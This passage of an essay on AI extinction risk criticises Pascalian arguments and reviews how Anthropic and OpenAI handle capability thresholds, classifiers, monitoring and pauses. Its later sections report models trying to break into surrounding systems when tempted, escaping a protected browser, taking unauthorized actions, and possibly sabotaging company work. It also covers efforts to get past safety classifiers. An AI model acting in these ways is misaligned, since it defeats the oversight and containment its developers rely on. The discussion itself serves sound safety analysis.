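The stranger then warns Pascal that he will face the same problem for the rest of his life. Driving to one shop might take him past an embassy, where he could crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. The other shop has bright orange packaging, which might make some future leader more aggressive. Pascal hopes that such stories cancel out, but the stranger, like Yudkowsky, replies that even a tiny imbalance would outweigh everything else.

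Balfour's stranger doesn't invent the stake and can't raise it at will, because the size of the Earth and the age of the Sun limit it. The argument is still absurd, even with a stake taken from respectable research. Its probabilities come only from Pascal's reluctance to say zero, and equally good stories support doing the opposite.

Thorstad doubts that the stake is as large as the papers suggest. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The future is then worth

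v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk of extinction is 20 percent per century, humanity probably won't last long, so the future is worth only four times as much as one century. At a risk of 0.1 percent, the future is worth nearly a thousand times as much as one century.

If people cut the risk in this century alone by a fraction f, the benefit is f × v, whatever the initial risk. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether it starts at 20 percent or 2 percent. When the risk is higher, halving it prevents more, but the future it protects is worth less because a later catastrophe is more likely to end it. Cutting the risk by a trillionth of its size is worth a trillionth of a century of everyone's life, which for 8 billion people adds up to about ten months of one person's life. Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

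Other assumptions make the future more valuable. The table gives the benefit of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like the present one. The last row uses an illustrative risk of one in a million for each later century.

| What happens after this century | Risk now is 20% | Risk now is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and value stay the same | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Risk stays the same, value grows steadily | 0.5 | 50 |
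| Risk stays the same, value grows with the square of time | 4.5 | 49,950 |
| Risk falls to one in a million, value stays the same | 20,000 | 200 |

People who think the danger is high can therefore claim astronomical stakes only if they expect the danger to pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined such a "time of perils", in which a civilisation acquires the means to destroy itself and then either does so or learns to control them. Thorstad thinks the evidence that the danger will pass is poor. An advocate might answer that a superintelligent machine under human control would protect humanity from later dangers. That may be right, but it is another forecast about a machine that doesn't exist, and the figure of 20,000 centuries depends on it.

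Thorstad's other paper examines a well-known claim Bostrom made in 2013, that if a billion people could live on Earth for the next billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that Bostrom's figure concerns the risk over the whole billion years. Even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long requires a risk of less than two in a million in each century. Estimates for the present century, including those of people who share Bostrom's concern, are often around 15 to 20 percent. By those estimates, Bostrom's reduction would require making the world about 100,000 times safer and keeping it that safe for ten million centuries.

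He also objects that calculations often include one danger and leave out the others. One study estimated that a $250 billion programme against engineered pandemics would save a year of life for between 13 cents and $5, using the most favourable of several estimates of the danger. If humanity also faces a 20 percent risk of extinction per century overall, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme lowers the risk only in this century, it rises to between $250 and $1,000. Leading health charities can save a year of life for about $100. Preventing an AI catastrophe would likewise leave humanity exposed to other dangers that may destroy it.

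*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that the background risk may be much lower than he assumes. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1 percent a year, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks is at least ten times too high. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average at Stern's rate, and 10,000 at a tenth of it. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should expect an average of 5,500 years. That is equivalent to a risk of about 0.018 percent a year, much closer to Ng's rate than to Stern's, though 5,500 years is still far less than a billion.

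The reply also quotes Nick Beckstead, who considers it overconfident to give a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. Even a 1 percent probability would make the future enormous in expectation, without relying on tiny probabilities. But there is little support for the 1 percent beyond the fact that nobody can rule out a long future. It is also hard to reconcile with a high risk from AI. As a reader of the essay on Pascal's wager pointed out, a higher chance of humanity dying out soon lowers the chance of the vast future that makes survival so valuable.

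### Counting only the living

Advocates can avoid this dispute by leaving out the far future, as Shulman and Thornley do. If the loss of all Americans is again valued at $3.3 quadrillion, a $1 billion measure has to lower the chance of extinction by at least one in 3.3 million to be worth its cost, and a $3 trillion measure by about one in 1,100.

This argument could justify research, testing and monitoring even if their effects were modest, and an expensive pause if it lowered the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. It doesn't rely on claims about the far future, so the objections to astronomical stakes don't affect it. It still requires an estimate of how much a measure would reduce the risk.

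Meeting the government's standard doesn't show that reducing extinction risk is more important than everything else. By that standard, a $5,000 gift is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about one in 660 billion. But a donor who could spend the money on bed nets and save a life for certain should require a larger reduction. Counting everyone now alive, the gift would have to lower the chance by one in 8 billion to save one life on average, more than 80 times as much.

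### Three arguments

In a Pascal's mugging, the probability is minute, the only evidence for the claim is that nobody can rule it out, someone can raise the stakes at will, and equally plausible claims recommend the opposite. Not every argument about AI has these features.

Safety testing is worth funding because credible estimates of the risk exceed the threshold for action. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and removes 1 percent of the risk. Given the number of American lives at stake, the programme is worth funding if the risk is above 0.003 percent. Most published estimates are far above that, and nobody has comparable evidence that testing leads to extinction. The weak point is the 1 percent figure, because if the programme removed only a millionth of the risk, the threshold would be 30 percent. If critics show that the tests don't work or that the estimates aren't credible, the argument's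 supporters should change their minds.

The argument that a technology should be banned because nobody can prove it safe has nearly every feature of a Pascal's mugging. It needs no evidence of danger, and it applies to every technology and even to the ban itself, since nobody can prove that a ban is safe. Leben gives the Pascalian version, in which any probability of an infinite loss outweighs any finite gain. His plausibility threshold excludes the most far-fetched dangers, but probability makes no difference above the threshold, so a one in a million chance justifies a ban as well as an even chance does.

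*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes a similar slip. After arguing that 1 percent is an ordinary probability, it says that people should freely develop only technologies they know for certain won't cause extinction. Nobody knows this for certain about malaria vaccines, which the essay gives as an example of a harmless technology. The essay accepts them because the chance of disaster is absurdly small, which is a good reason but relies on low probability rather than certainty.

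Someone can also defend a ban without Pascalian reasoning. A ban that would cost Americans $100 trillion in lost benefits and halve the risk is worth the cost if the risk is above about 6 percent. Many people would dispute all three figures, but unlike the demand for proof, this argument rests on figures that people can dispute.

Suppose a donor could reduce the risk of extinction by one part in 10¹⁵ by giving away everything they own. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the gift would save eight millionths of a life on average, which is worth $80 at $10 million a life. Nobody should give up everything for that, although $20 might be reasonable if the reduction were real. With Balfour's ten quadrillion future people, the same gift would save 10 lives, and with a septillion it would save a billion. The decision therefore depends on the number of future people, which nobody can estimate.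 Nor can anyone detect an effect of one part in 10¹⁵, so the gift might just as well increase the risk. As Yudkowsky would point out, even a donor who believes in the septillion people should look for something better to do, such as research that lowers the risk by one in a billion, which would achieve a million times as much.

### When the probability stops mattering

The simplest way to recognise Pascalian reasoning is to lower the probability and see whether the conclusion changes. The table applies this check to the testing programme and the two arguments for a ban.

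| Risk of extinction from AI | $1 billion testing programme that removes 1% of the risk | Ban that costs $100 trillion and removes half the risk | Ban because nobody can prove AI safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.01% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1 in a million | No | No | Yes |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | No | No | Yes |

The testing programme is worthwhile at every risk from 0.01 to 10 percent. This wide range isn't suspicious, because the programme is cheap enough that people who disagree about the risk by a factor of a thousand can still agree to pay for it. Its supporters can also state the level of risk below which it would stop being worthwhile. The demand for proof that AI is safe has no such cutoff, because nobody can provide that proof at any of these levels of risk.

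The donor's argument can also escape the test if an advocate raises the number of future people. With ten quadrillion future people, the gift stops being attractive if the reduction in risk is a million times smaller. The advocate can then add that humanity might settle other galaxies, which makes the number of future people large enough for the gift to be attractive again. Each of these futures may be a reasonable subject for research, but the reasoning becomes Pascalian when the advocate looks for a larger future only because the probability has fallen.

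## How AI companies act on risks they cannot rule out

Companies that build the most advanced AI models sometimes take precautions against dangers they cannot rule out. In May 2025 Anthropic gave a new model stronger protections because it could not show that the model didn't need them. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on its next flagship model for a similar reason. Each company was dealing with one dangerous ability in one model, and could test for that ability. Neither relied on a probability of extinction.

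### The rule

A company first describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur produce a biological weapon. It then tests new models for that ability. If a model has it, or if the tests can't rule it out, the company adds safeguards.

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger protections for models that reached a threshold and for models that, in the company's words, it had "not yet determined" to be "sufficiently far below" one. The burden of proof therefore fell on anyone who wanted to keep the weaker protections.

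OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of model capability. A model is "High" if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release. A model is "Critical" if it opens up a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards even during development. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model, it must "halt further development". Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so a model can reach either level without being able to cause extinction.

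OpenAI's written rule depends less than Anthropic's on whether a risk can be ruled out. A group of senior staff judges from all the evidence whether a model has crossed a threshold, and work on safeguards starts once a model "appears likely" to cross one. In practice, OpenAI has also acted when it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used its rule this way for Claude Opus 4. The threshold was whether the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody can test this directly, so Anthropic tested the model on tasks that stand in for parts of the process and asked outside experts to try to misuse it.

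Opus 4 did clearly better on some of these tasks than the previous model, and some of the experts found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested. Anthropic still did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold. The company released Opus 4 under its third level of protection, ASL-3, while it continued to investigate.

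Anthropic ran the same tests on Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model it launched at the same time. Sonnet 4 had improved only modestly and was far below the threshold, so it didn't need ASL-3. Anthropic also ruled out the need for the stricter ASL-4 on Opus 4.

Most of the new protections targeted long, detailed help with making weapons. Classifiers, AI models that check what users ask and what the main model answers, blocked a narrow range of dangerous information, at first only about biological weapons. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could get exemptions from this blocking. Anthropic offered rewards to anyone who found a reliable way past the classifiers. It also limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief would struggle to copy the model's huge file of parameters unnoticed.

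Anthropic reserved the right to remove these protections if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold, but it released its later flagship models under ASL-3 too. The protections did not always work as intended. In August 2026 the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A company that adds a safeguard because it is unsure about a model also needs to check that the safeguard works.

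### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, trained it to refuse dangerous requests, and monitored its conversations. The company took these steps without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, as it explained in the agent's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model.

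OpenAI did the same for cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. A model is High in this category if it can carry out whole cyberattacks against reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit important security flaws automatically. OpenAI again had no definitive evidence that the model could do either, but could not rule it out. The company strengthened its cyber safeguards with each later launch and assessed a successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. If the February rating was premature, it was probably only a few months early, and OpenAI gained practice with safeguards it soon needed.

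### A threshold that became hard to exclude

Another of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to identify the main risks from that model pursuing its own goals and explain how the company had reduced them. Anthropic (2026) announced on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

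As well as relying on those judgements, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The company was doing much of what the threshold would have required, so a mistake about whether the model had crossed it mattered less.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and question wording, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. These flaws show how weak the evidence had become, though not that the model was dangerous.

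### Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026, after a few days of testing a model called Astra, the company concluded that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

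OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also expanded its monitoring, which used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watched. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

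Fortune (2026) described the slowdown as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. But the two-week pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, so the test results explain only some of the slowdown.

Further tests led OpenAI to announce on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

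After 25 days, OpenAI formally found that Astra was Critical, so the precaution had been right. But in the same announcement, it said Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. It had already decided that development could continue, and had restarted the large training run four days earlier. OpenAI never halted all work on Astra, and under its framework the company itself decides which safeguards are good enough to end a halt.

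Some of the evidence for those safeguards was encouraging. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests that tempted it to cheat, whereas Astra never tried. In tests that used tricks to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Because Astra still complied with about one in twelve, OpenAI also relied on classifiers and monitoring. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had already slipped by "a certain number of weeks".

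### What the companies did next

In September, OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most powerful models, and it held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a new requirement for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. A model now has to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. Someone has to give positive reasons for thinking the model is safe enough, so a failure to find danger is not sufficient.

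Anthropic's doubts about automated research also grew. By August, it had redefined the threshold as AI doubling the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings what would previously have taken two. That month it reported that this had not happened, but that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. Models were scoring so highly on its best tests of research tasks that the tests no longer measured much.

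METR examined the unredacted report and calculated from Anthropic's own figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, so that one year of work yielded almost two years of progress at the earlier rate. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, but Zinner notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

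Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe such risks to investors. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company warned in early November that it might soon reach the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but admitted that this was uncertain. The next day it stated that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that these judgements can both be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where Anthropic's research is heading.

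Acting on a forecast makes sense when the evidence comes late. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because the company hasn't published enough of the evidence behind it or specified which future models it means.

In a post on 30 November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, and recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay.

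### Why "cannot rule out" is usable here

In these cases, "cannot rule out" refers to a specific hypothesis that a test could have excluded. The company responds in a limited way and can reconsider when it has better evidence. The claim that AI may destroy humanity lacks most of these features.

| | Astra may have reached the Critical cyber threshold | AI may destroy humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | One model can carry out attacks of a described kind | Any future system, by any means, at any time |
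| Test | Difficult hacking tasks that a weaker model would fail | No single test could exclude it |
| Response | Isolation, monitoring and some delay | Anything from more research to a worldwide ban |
| Review | OpenAI gathers more evidence and decides again | No agreed finding would end the precautions |

The test matters most. Sonnet 4 shows that Anthropic's tests could clear a model, so their failure to clear Opus 4 was informative. (What such tests can exclude also depends on how well they match real use.)

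Breaking the broader claim into steps can make it easier to test, but the companies have done only part of this work. OpenAI's framework fully covers a danger only if someone can describe how it would cause severe harm and can measure the ability involved. It covers AI that improves itself, partly because this could threaten human control. But OpenAI put an AI's ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown in a separate group for further research, because it thought nobody yet understood well enough how this could lead to severe harm. That ability is central to many accounts of how AI could cause extinction. The danger could still be serious, but companies can't yet use a rule that depends on tests to decide what to do about it.

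The rule can also miss dangers that nobody has thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

### Companies judging themselves

OpenAI's advisory group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders make the decisions, with oversight from a board committee. The leaders have a financial interest in finding a model ready. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 version isn't much of a commitment because it does not say how confident the company must be that its safeguards work.

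Stelling and colleagues found similar problems across the industry. The twelve policies scored from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Companies often promised only to "consider" major steps such as a pause, and none clearly defined how much risk it would accept. The study scored written promises, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. But vague promises make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept them. This weakens laws such as California's SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own policy.

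Anthropic also sets some of its own goals and judges whether it has met them. In February 2026 it planned to develop an internal method for getting past its weapons classifiers that was at least as good as the combined efforts of participants in its public reward programme. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it compared the two and met the goal almost three months early. Giving outsiders access helps more than this self-assessment. For example, METR could question the claims about automated research because Anthropic let it read the unredacted report.

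### Costs for legitimate users

Safeguards also stop people who mean no harm. Suppose 10 of every 10 million conversations are serious attempts to make a weapon. Even an accurate classifier, which catches nine of them and wrongly blocks only one in 1,000 legitimate conversations, would block about 10,000 legitimate conversations along with those nine attempts.

OpenAI warned that Astra's checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people who defend computer systems. OpenAI most wants to help these people, since they could use Astra to repair flaws before attackers find them. Exemptions for vetted users reduce the disruption, but they favour established organisations over independent researchers and students. A company should impose such burdens only in proportion to the danger, which is harder to do when it doesn't know whether the danger is real.

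### When nothing can be ruled out

Anthropic's rule of adding stronger protections when it cannot rule out a danger stops distinguishing between models once they all do well on the tests. If Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had both got perfect scores, Anthropic could not have ruled out the danger for either one. It would have had to give every new model the stronger protections, or find another basis for deciding which models needed them.

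Harder tests can restore the distinction as long as experts can invent tasks that the models can't do. For automated research, Anthropic turned to surveys, measurements of its overall progress and finally forecasts. Each of these relies more on judgement than a test with right and wrong answers. A company that applies the strongest safeguards to every model may be acting sensibly, but it has to justify doing so on grounds other than its test results.

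### Giving up the promise to pause

The most demanding response is to stop training or deploying a model. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this unconditional commitment, so Anthropic need not pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

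According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, the company's reason was that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. In April Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it considers this appropriate. Amodei adds that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Until then, he thinks it can do more good by leading the industry, because rivals copy responsible practices that attract employees and customers.

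Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, cited the change as one of several reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes how Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions, including delaying an earlier model and filtering questions about biology very strictly. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions cost the company a good deal, though he thinks circumstances forced some of them.

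Anthropic could be right that a pause by one company would remove little of the risk and might even add to it. But every company can say the same about its rivals, and if they all do, none will pause. OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must then announce the change, show that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

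Both companies have since slowed down when they were not strictly obliged to. In the summer Anthropic paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios points out in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), however, that neither company was stopping. While it lasts, a voluntary delay protects people as well as a promised one. But rivals and governments can't count on it in advance, and the company can end it when the delay becomes more of a burden.

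Like Amodei, OpenAI now wants rules that apply to its competitors too. On 30 November it called for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Developers would first have to show that people can monitor the system's behaviour well enough. Under such a rule, a developer that could not rule out a danger would have to wait.
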